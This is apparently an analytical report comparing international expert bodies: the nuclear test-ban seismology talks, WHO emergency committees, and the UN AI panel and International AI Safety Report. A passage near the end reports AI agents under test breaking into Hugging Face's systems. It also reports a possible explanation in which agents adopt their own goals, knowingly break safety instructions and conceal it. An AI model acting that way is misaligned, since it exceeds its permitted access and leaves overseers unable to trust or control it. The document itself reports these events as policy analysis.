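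For months the Soviet government refused to consider the new data. It had accepted foreign observers, inspections and 15 to 20 posts on its territory to get an agreed report, which it expected to lead to a treaty. The Americans wanted to reopen that report using data that only they had collected, with instruments that did not meet the agreed specification. The cavity theory came partly from Latter, a declared opponent of a ban. Fedorov asked Latter whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent its end.

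The American scientists thought they were correcting an estimate. They had known very little about underground explosions in 1958 and now knew more. Fisk pointed out that no existing instrument, Soviet or otherwise, met the agreed specification. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported arms control, defended the cavity theory alongside Latter, which suggests the theory was more than a political device.

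American and Soviet seismologists finally met in November and December 1959, with a small British delegation. Barth found that the scientists' positions split entirely along national lines, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the US government had told its scientists to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough that each side could interpret them in a way that suited its government.

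The experts could not agree on a joint conclusion. They attached some agreed technical improvements to their report, followed by separate Soviet, British and American statements. Diplomats who could not judge the seismology had to choose between their own country's scientists and the other side's.

Officials at home could not always guide the experts either. In other talks in 1959, on detecting tests at high altitude, an American negotiator cabled the State Department for permission to disagree with the Soviets on one point. The department cabled back to ask what an ionospheric radar was. The negotiator referred the department to the president's science adviser, whose specialist on the subject was in Geneva with the delegation. The negotiator recalled in a letter to Physics Today (1998) that the experts ended up writing their own instructions.

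### What later tests showed

The American correction greatly overstated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. In 1959 Carl Romney, the US Air Force seismologist who presented the new data, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was apparent that the number was about zero. Romney had also estimated that 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide had a magnitude of 4 or more, but the later figure is about 7,500.

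Neither side had realised how much the type of rock affected the strength of an explosion's seismic signals. In 1961 a three-kiloton American explosion in salt produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one in the softer rock of Nevada. Explosions at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, later turned out to produce stronger signals than explosions of the same yield in Nevada.

Later figures from Richards and Zavales allow a rough check on the estimates of 1959. A one-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of about 3.9. If the number of earthquakes falls tenfold with each added unit of magnitude, about 9,000 a year are stronger than that. The same explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 4.45, and about 2,700 earthquakes a year are stronger. So the 1958 estimate of 10,000 was nearly right for Nevada, the Soviet estimate of 3,000 was nearly right for Kazakhstan, and the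 American figure of 25,000 was too high for both. The Soviet scientists were partly lucky, because they had worked from the Nevada data and their country had not yet tested underground.

The cavity theory was right in principle. Chemical explosions in 1960 supported it, although they suggested the effect was smaller than a factor of 300. But building a suitable cavity was difficult even when it did not have to be kept secret. In 1962 an American project planned one for an explosion of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started construction.

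Better estimates might not have produced a full ban. In early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, Khrushchev would accept only two or three, and many US senators opposed a full ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, and governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Still, with fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests, the United States would have had a weaker case for frequent inspections.

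### Twenty years of testing the system

The quarrel did lead to much better seismology. In the early 1960s the US Defense Department increased government funding for the field more than thirtyfold, according to Barth, and the United States set up a standardized network of about 125 stations around the world. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had demanded in 1963.

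Experts from different countries still met only occasionally. After a meeting in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would achieve little without a lasting group and a clear mandate. In July 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Rodolfo Console, an Italian member of the group, recounts the two researchers' conclusion in *The GSE Story* (2025).

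The conference asked the Group to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to transmit their data quickly, and centres to process the data. The Group did not have to say whether the system was good enough for a treaty or how many inspections a treaty needed, the questions on which technical talks had previously become political.

Governments chose the members but mostly sent working seismologists. Norway's foreign ministry, for instance, asked NORSAR, the institute that ran the country's large seismic array, to name experts. Twenty-seven countries took part in the first year, including the Soviet Union, which joined after the first session. The Group had only two chairs in twenty years, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its scientific secretary throughout.

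The Group proposed its basic design in 1978. More than fifty stations would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Data centres could then ask for the full recording of any event that looked suspicious. Over the next two decades the Group tested the design in three worldwide trials, mostly on natural earthquakes. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the trials developed, as does Console.

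| Trial | Stations | Countries | Data centres | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 | 37 | 3 | Most procedures for exchanging basic measurements worked, but equipment and standards needed improvement |
| April–June 1991 | 60 | 34 | 4 | Full recordings improved the results, and the final system should have one data centre |
| January 1995–February 2000 | 151 planned (58 primary, 93 auxiliary) | More than 50 | 1 | A single centre could collect data continuously and publish a daily list of events |

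The trials also exposed practical problems. Software that had worked in the second trial was inadequate for the third, which used a method developed at NORSAR. The Group noted in a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1996) that it had temporarily withdrawn some auxiliary stations because they were unreliable. The Group could fix such faults before a treaty depended on the network.

Politics still affected the pace of the work. Soviet experts did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva until after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and this exchange became part of the second trial.

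In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union also each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let visitors from the other country measure the yield there. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected the Soviets of exceeding it because explosions in Kazakhstan produced such strong signals. Scientists could now compare the yields measured on site with the signals at distant stations and correct for the different rock. NORSAR had developed a more reliable way to estimate yields from a distance, using a type of wave that the local rock affected less, and its estimate for the Soviet explosion was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues report that the argument over yields then ended, although they have an interest in stressing NORSAR's part.

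### From the trials to the treaty

Governments began negotiating a full test ban in 1994, and the third trial started during the talks. Ringdal and colleagues say the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's results. As former participants, they might exaggerate its influence, but the treaty's design supports their claim. Like the trial, the treaty uses a single data centre and two types of seismic station. The 50 primary stations send data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary stations supply recordings on request. The data centre, in Vienna, also took over software from the trial.

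The total of 170 stations happens to match the upper figure for land posts in the 1958 report. Equipment has improved so much since then that, according to Richards and Zavales, the 50 primary stations alone should detect weaker events than the experts expected the whole earlier network to detect.

Under the treaty, the staff in Vienna supply data and analysis, but governments decide whether a country has broken the rules, so scientists there don't have to accuse a country of cheating. Governments therefore need their own experts to interpret the data, which favours countries with strong seismological institutes.

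The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Records from the Cold War also suggest that distant stations can be reliable. When researchers later compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet lists of tests, they found that it "had them all", according to a review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Neither result shows how well the network would detect a very small test that a government had tried to hide.

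Joint measurement probably helped the Group's work to last. In 1959 the Soviets could reject the Hardtack data partly because only the Americans had collected them. In the Group's trials, many countries supplied recordings and helped to analyse them, and the second trial had data centres in Moscow and the United States. A government that disputed a result could check it against recordings from its own stations.

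But the Group also had better computers, a narrower task, no deadline and, in its last years, a Soviet and then a Russian government that wanted to cooperate. Its members could still disagree about politics. After the first trial, some delegations wanted the Group's future work to take account of the Conference on Disarmament's discussions on a test ban, and others objected, according to the Group's report to the conference.

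The hurried agreement of 1958 opened the way to political talks ten weeks later, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing for almost three years. The Group, by contrast, worked for 18 years before treaty negotiations began. Governments that need an answer within months, as the United States and China might on AI, cannot wait for three worldwide trials. But they could agree at the start how their experts will collect new data together and when to revise the estimate. In 1959 the two sides had no such procedure and spent most of the year arguing over whether to discuss the new data.

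The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network is operating.

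## Health emergencies: expert advice within days, with one official deciding

The test-ban experts had two decades to design and test their monitoring system, but health experts may have to give advice the same afternoon an unknown disease crosses a border. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on the international spread of disease, they advise the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. He alone decides whether to declare an international emergency, so he can act quickly without waiting for governments to agree. Governments can still reject the advice that comes with the declaration.

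### Who advises and who decides

The Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" only if an event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially needs a coordinated international response. Governments chose these broad criteria in 2005 because the previous rules covered only a short list of named diseases and so did not apply to SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread around the world in 2003. Unlike the tuna commission's formula, the criteria include no numerical test, so somebody has to judge each case.

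The Director-General keeps a roster of experts, and every government may have one person added to it. For each event he sets up a separate Emergency Committee. Its members serve as experts, not as delegates, and have a duty of confidentiality. In slides on the committee for the 2022 mpox outbreak, WHO (2023) explains that staff put the documents on a shared site and the members meet by video.

The Director-General must first consult the affected country's government. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis by Reza Khabook of the University of Cologne, if the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General then asks the committee which measures to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, he follows a separate procedure and hears the committee before deciding. In practice, every Director-General before 2026 convened the committee before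 declaring an emergency.

The declaration comes with "temporary recommendations", which do not bind governments. A government may take stricter measures, but if it turns travellers or goods away, or holds them up for more than 24 hours, it must send WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then ask it to reconsider.

### January 2020

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, by teleconference, for four and a half hours. Its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was an international emergency, so they advised that it was not and offered to meet again within days. That day the Chinese authorities announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and the Director-General called the committee back for the 23rd. The members heard from the health ministries of China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea, and disagreed again (WHO, 2020).

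A week later the committee members agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared an emergency. The figures come from that first report and from WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020).

| | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Cases abroad | Reported in Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Singapore | 83 in 18 countries |
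| Spread from person to person | In Wuhan and elsewhere in China | Also in three other countries |
| Committee's view | Divided | Criteria met |

Confirmed cases rose almost fourteenfold in a week, although some of the rise was probably due to wider testing.

The outbreak arguably met all three criteria on 23 January. The virus was new, and a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. Travellers had already carried it to other countries, and the committee expected it to reach more. The committee also asked for an international mission to China and for all countries to share their data, which suggests that the outbreak needed a coordinated response.

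The members who wanted to wait had reasons for doubt. They did not know how far the virus was spreading between people. The first estimate was that each infected person would infect 1.4 to 2.5 others, enough for the outbreak to grow, but it was preliminary. Even on 30 January, all but seven of the 83 people infected abroad had been to China. But the criteria require a risk of international spread, and a committee that waits for proof of sustained transmission abroad will give its advice too late.

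The effect of the week's delay is harder to judge. On 23 January the committee told all countries to prepare for containment, with active surveillance, early detection, isolation of patients and tracing of their contacts. It repeated that instruction word for word on the 30th. A health ministry that read the first statement closely therefore had most of the advice a week before the emergency declaration, but a minister who heard only that there was no international emergency could easily have concluded that preparation was not urgent.

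### What a yes-or-no alarm does to advice

According to WHO, several members thought it too early for a declaration in January because of its "restrictive and binary nature". They objected to the form of the declaration rather than to the evidence. An expert who thinks an outbreak is serious but still uncertain cannot say so in a yes-or-no answer.

Experts also know that if an emergency is declared, other governments may close their borders, which hurts the country that reported the outbreak and may make the next country slower to report one. Under the rules, the Director-General must consider the risk of interference with international traffic, along with the risks to health and of international spread. So when a committee advises against a declaration, outsiders can't easily tell whether its members doubted the evidence or feared how governments would react to a declaration. The reports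 of January 2020 don't settle this, because they give no names, no count of members on each side, and no mention of trade as a reason for waiting.

An Emergency Committee has to estimate the risk and judge how much risk is acceptable in the same few hours, whereas the tuna commission leaves the judgment about acceptable risk to governments.

On 23 January the committee proposed an intermediate level of alert, and on 30 January it asked again, this time for one that would not require governments to renegotiate the Regulations. Governments did renegotiate them, but they added a new highest level instead of an intermediate one. Under amendments adopted in 2024 and in force since September 2025, the Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency" when an infectious disease is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems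 and disrupt societies.

The new "pandemic emergency" level does not help with an outbreak like the one of January 2020, because the Director-General would face the same yes-or-no decision on declaring an emergency, at the same threshold. It may help a little with the fear of overreaction. He can now declare an emergency while stating that it is not a pandemic emergency, which should calm governments that take any declaration as a warning of the next Covid-19.

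In the resolution on the amendments, governments also asked WHO to develop a risk assessment method for these decisions and to review it regularly with them. If the method defines "extraordinary", it could keep the assessment of the evidence separate from fear of the consequences, though a very exact definition might not fit an unforeseen disease.

### May 2026: the declaration comes first

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency.

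The Director-General had ten confirmed cases, far fewer than the committee had in January 2020. Eight were in the Congolese province of Ituri and two were in Kampala, Uganda. There were also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other. He concluded from this that the outbreak was probably much larger than the count. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo virus. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he applied the three criteria one by one, then explained that he had not yet convened the committee.

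Tedros told reporters three days later that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and justified the step by the need for urgent action. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that this was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

Declaring first saved two days, but investigators and laboratories had needed ten days to identify the virus, which had been circulating for some time before anyone raised the alert. Faster detection would therefore have saved more time than any change to the committee. Khabook partly blames the United States for the late detection. It cancelled about 80% of its aid agency's global health awards, which ended the work of thousands of community health workers who used to report unusual illness. He doesn't estimate how much earlier they would have noticed this outbreak.

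The declaration was already public when the committee met on 19 May, so disagreeing would have meant contradicting it. This makes the committee's agreement weaker evidence than the same view given beforehand. The committee could still influence the recommended measures. On 17 May WHO had advised that no country should restrict travel or trade in any way, because such measures "have no basis in science". The recommendations that followed the committee's meeting were more careful. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), Tedros recommended against suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time these temporary recommendations are issued", and sorted countries into three groups by their level of risk. He also warned laboratories that GeneXpert, a widely used testing machine, cannot detect this virus.

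The 2026 decision was more accountable than that of January 2020. One named official gave his reasons under each legal criterion, with figures that outsiders could check. In 2020 the public learned that unnamed members held "divergent views". Having a single decision-maker also makes it clear whom to blame, which would matter just as much if a technical body on AI were given the emergency powers some people want it to have.

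But publishing reasons does not stop an official from making a bad decision, and the committee cannot overrule him. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, reportedly against the view of most of the committee's members. If he can declare an emergency before the committee meets and go against its advice once it has met, the main check on him comes later, from governments. At the 2027 World Health Assembly, their annual meeting, they will review how the amended Regulations are working.

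### What governments did next

An American travel ban took effect on 18 May, the day after the declaration and the day before the committee met. It applied to certain foreign travellers who had recently been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026) lists similar bans by Bahrain, Jordan and Rwanda a week later. Canada and the Bahamas followed on 26 May, according to MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*. Uganda closed its border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four weeks, except to Ebola teams, food and cargo.

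In total, at least seven governments restricted travel within two weeks, after WHO had publicly advised against it. The two press lists focus on governments that took measures, so they aren't enough to calculate what share of governments followed the advice. The same reports include India and Kenya, which increased screening but banned no one.

In Kampala on 8 June, Tedros asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda, which had just closed one of its own borders. He argued that the country was reporting openly and that the restrictions harmed its economy while doing little against the disease, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

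Governments had a better case for travel restrictions than WHO acknowledged in its first statement. Khabook writes that studies of past outbreaks found that they delay the spread of disease but do not prevent it, and that the effect soon wears off unless a country also tests people and traces contacts. A few weeks' delay may still be worthwhile if a government uses the time to prepare. By claiming that restrictions had no scientific basis, WHO made its advice easier to dismiss.

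The bans are harder to defend under the Regulations, which allow extra measures only if nothing less restrictive would protect people equally well. The American and Jordanian bans exempt the countries' own citizens, although a citizen returning from Ituri may carry the virus just as easily as a foreigner. Governments can hardly shut out their own citizens, but if screening and monitoring are enough for citizens, they might be enough for other travellers too. On 22 May the United States extended its ban even to green card holders, who live there permanently, but still let US passport holders in after screening.

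During the Covid-19 pandemic, Khabook notes, governments routinely cited the declaration in emergency decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. In 2026 several governments reacted to the emergency at once but rejected the recommended response. Nobody can tell how many would have imposed the same bans without a declaration, since they learned of the outbreak at almost the same time as it was declared an emergency.

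A declaration is also meant to bring help. WHO released $3.9 million from its emergency fund, and the European Union sent €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. Khabook judges the response inadequate. The United States had been WHO's largest contributor before it withdrew, and WHO had cut programmes in both affected countries for lack of money. His analysis covers mainly Western donors, so it leaves out much of what African governments did.

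By the committee's second meeting, on 18 August, Uganda had gone a month without a new case, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had screened travellers, postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people, and closed the border. The figures don't show which of these measures mattered. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee found the growth of the epidemic "of grave concern".

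WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths by 2 December. Health workers were following up about 80% of the people who had been in contact with a patient, against a target of 95%. WHO attributes the shortfall to fighting, lack of money and transport, poor mobile coverage, and people who were afraid or had fled.

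## The first international panels on AI: the UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Unlike WHO's emergency committees, the two international panels on AI don't advise an official who can act the same day. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports to every government. The International AI Safety Report comes from a separate group of experts that began work after a summit in Britain in 2023. Both groups publish without asking governments to approve the text, and governments don't have to decide anything in response.

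### The resolution and the bargain behind it

In September 2024 governments promised a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on digital technology. Eleven months later they agreed on its terms in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, and can add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can't tell governments what to do.

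The Secretary-General recommends the members of the UN scientific panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve.

The panel may not deal with military AI, a restriction that widened during the negotiations. In the second draft (UN, 2025), it appeared only in a description of the Compact. The third draft, of June 2025, applied it to the resolution itself, and the fourth, of July, extended it to everything the panel does. Two rival states that wanted to limit each other's military AI would therefore have to get technical advice elsewhere.

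Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that his side wanted governments to have more say over nominations and a way to give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the experts. This is one side's account, but the final text is consistent with it. Governments can question the co-chairs and give their views at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they can't instruct the panel or edit its work.

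Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, and governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance. Oweke explains that these agencies compete for money and mandates, and sometimes lobby governments or give them self-serving advice about the rules. Governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on a group of many agencies. The resolution mentions that group, but the Secretary-General put the head of the digital office in charge. The UN's telecommunications agency and its education and science agency also help to staff the secretariat, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

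Governments could not agree on detailed rules either. The resolution does not specify how the panel adopts a report, who reviews a draft, or who decides whether a member has a conflict of interest. Member governments settle such questions for the climate panel, but the AI panel's members had to work out their own methods in their first few months. This strengthens their independence, but diplomats have no agreed procedure for checking how a finding got into the report.

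The Assembly also gave the panel no budget of its own and asked for voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and one private funder, the Omidyar Network Fund, have supported it so far.

### The vote on the members

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's records, but member states disagreed over naming the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's account of the meeting records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

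The American delegate told the Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This objection is hard to apply to the panel itself, because governments cede no authority to it. But a government could reasonably expect others to cite the panel's findings later in support of binding rules.

The United States also complained that the selection was not transparent, and this objection has more substance. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. These were the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency, and its education and science agency, which now staff the panel's secretariat. The Assembly then received a finished list of 40 names. The list includes two Americans and two Chinese, so the panel has American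 scientists despite the American vote.

### A report in under four months

The UN panel's members first met online on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 virtual meetings. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the writing had taken about a month and a half. She added that the figures ran only to May, which in this field "already feels like a while ago", according to the UN's automatic transcript of the launch.

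The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI systems are improving faster than anyone can test or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A few companies in a few countries control the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal, will obey its instructions. Researchers have recorded cases of agents breaking them.

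The benefits depend heavily on how people use AI. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and the later harm was smaller. An education minister could use a finding like this because it compares two designs and measures the result.

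The panel worked quickly, and its report was checked less thoroughly as a result. Its account of the process mentions no outside review, and the members describe the report as a basis for wider expert consultation later. The executive summary sometimes claims more than the chapters do, which reviewers might have caught. According to the summary, automated chemistry laboratories have made the discovery of materials more than ten times faster. The chapters say only that such laboratories produce more than ten times as much data. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding applies only to the United States.

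These mistakes don't affect the main warnings, but busy ministers will mostly read the summary. Line-by-line approval, which the climate panel uses, has drawbacks, but it would probably have caught both mistakes.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and late evidence

The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. According to the disclaimer at the front, the report reflects "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described it differently at the launch, as "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report records no dissents by name, so a reader can't tell which findings all 40 members support and which a few doubt. The Stockholm committee and the ozone panel have to record such doubts.

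The report also lacks a fixed scale of confidence like the one climate scientists use when they call a finding "very likely". Instead, the members list seven areas in which they can't yet draw firm conclusions, including the effects of AI on employment, the risk that it will help terrorists make biological weapons, and whether existing rules on AI work. One American study found a relative decline in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while Danish data show almost no effect. Forecasts of the overall economic effect vary even more. One conservative estimate is that productivity will rise by less than 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

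The panel gave two conflicting explanations for why such forecasts differ. Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they imagine different futures for AI. But according to a footnote in the report, based on a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, most of the disagreement remains even when the experts assume the same rate of progress in AI, and it concerns how labour markets will respond. If the footnote is right, better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to settle the argument about jobs.

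Bengio also told reporters that the technology's future was highly uncertain, and that companies could "hit a wall" within a month, though he knew of no evidence for it. The report's section on future trajectories describes only one sequence of events, ending with AI systems that improve themselves, so a minister would learn more about the range of possibilities from the press conference.

The panel borrowed its best-known idea, the "evidence dilemma", from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Governments that act now have too little evidence, but better evidence may come too late to be useful. Bengio explained that studies of employment take a year or two, and by the time they appear, the AI systems in them are out of date. The members think the problem is "serious but not insurmountable" and point to tests that researchers keep updating, methods for examining what happens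 inside a model, and monitoring of AI systems after release.

WHO's emergency committee faced the same problem in January 2020, but it had legal criteria for what counted as an emergency. Nobody has set a threshold for AI at which governments would have to act on incomplete evidence, and a panel that isn't allowed to prescribe policy can't propose one.

In practice the members found it hard to avoid recommending policies. They write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that governance most urgently needs to shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. At the launch a journalist asked whether the panel was repeating an early mistake of climate scientists, who had described the problem for years without recommending anything. Bengio rightly answered that mixing the truth with preferences distorts it, and gave the wrangling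 over the climate panel's summary as an example.

Bradley McNeil, who studies how the UN talks about AI, doubts that the panel could follow it. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), he argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. His main example is that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while favouring a rapid spread of AI to poorer countries, which would depend on investment from those companies. The members do discuss this danger, and suggest that countries pool money and computing power. But McNeil is right that the resolution's broad mandate, unlike the narrow questions that governments put to the ozone panel, leaves the members to choose what matters.

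### Geneva, and the brief on an AI break-in

At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Five days later they met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution had created. The resolution gave the meeting no power to prescribe anything, although Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The Dialogue lasts at most two days and includes companies and campaign groups as well as governments. Its two co-chairs, who this time came from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary at the end. Governments had no text to adopt, and so no formal way to accept or reject the panel's findings.

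Negotiations come later, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, at which governments may also decide whether the panel continues in its present form. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its next annual report is due in time for the New York meeting. The panel can therefore update its evidence at least once before governments agree even on priorities.

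On 19 June, before the report came out, the co-chairs answered questions at the General Assembly. Bengio recalled that member states asked mostly about the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and about their dependence on foreign systems. The report covers these subjects at length. The panel has also said it will take on new tasks if governments set them. This partly restores the channel for government requests that developing countries failed to get into the resolution.

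The panel worked faster in response to an event than it did on its own timetable. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. None of the subjects the panel had suggested in July for its briefs was an accident of this kind. The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

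The panel's release gives two explanations of the break-in. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Ordinary security rules and inspections would prevent many such incidents if the first explanation is mostly right. If the second is right, those measures may fail against a more capable system that understands and plans around them.

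The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. The members neither predict a severe loss of control nor treat the uncertainty as reassuring. This careful position is more useful to a diplomat than a single forecast. The press release is less careful. It includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which a single incident can hardly establish, though the panel also draws on wider research.

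### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 about 30 countries met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to commission a shared scientific report on the most advanced AI. Bengio chairs this report too. An interim version appeared in May 2024. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, which they presented at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated one person to the report's advisory panel.

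The nominees give technical feedback on drafts, and the chair and the writers decide what to do with it. A government that dislikes a graph can have its nominee object, but it can't get the graph deleted, as it might be able to in the climate panel. The weakness is that much depends on the judgement of one chair and his writers.

The 2026 edition came out in February. Bengio said it was meant to give decision-makers "the rigorous evidence needed" to make AI safe and beneficial, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. The list of countries with nominees includes China but not the United States, although the American government helped start the project at Bletchley. It is unclear from the list whether Washington disagreed with the findings or had lost interest. Its vote against the UN panel the same month suggests a general dislike of international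 bodies on AI more than disagreement with particular findings.

Because no nominee has a veto, the report could be published without American support. But the United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, so any rules that governments base on the report would have much less effect without American support.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | A chair and a group of writers |
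| What governments do | Appoint members, and give views up to twice a year | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Time from the founding decision to the first report | 21 months | 6 months for the interim version, 15 for the full one |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and other effects of non-military AI | Abilities, risks and safety of the most advanced AI |
| The United States in 2026 | Voted against the appointments | Has no nominee |

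Governments took 17 months to agree on the UN panel's terms and appoint its members, who wrote quickly once they had met. The Safety Report started sooner because it needed neither a General Assembly resolution nor agreement on 40 members. But the longer process gave the UN panel members from all five of the UN's regional groups and the votes of 117 governments, so a country that was not invited to the Bletchley summit has less reason to call the findings other countries' work.

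Neither group can make a company hand over unpublished data. The UN panel's members write that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and mostly choose which results government experts see. Without independent testing of the kind common for medicines and aircraft, confidence in a model "largely depends on developer goodwill". A diplomat who reads either report therefore gets a good summary of what is public, but may not learn about a dangerous ability that a company has found and not disclosed.

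The two reports are also less independent of each other than they seem. They share a chair, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's member of the UN panel, contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and companies' control over safety tests. When the same warning appears in both reports, a government should check the studies behind it before treating it as two independent findings.

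### Company employees on the UN panel

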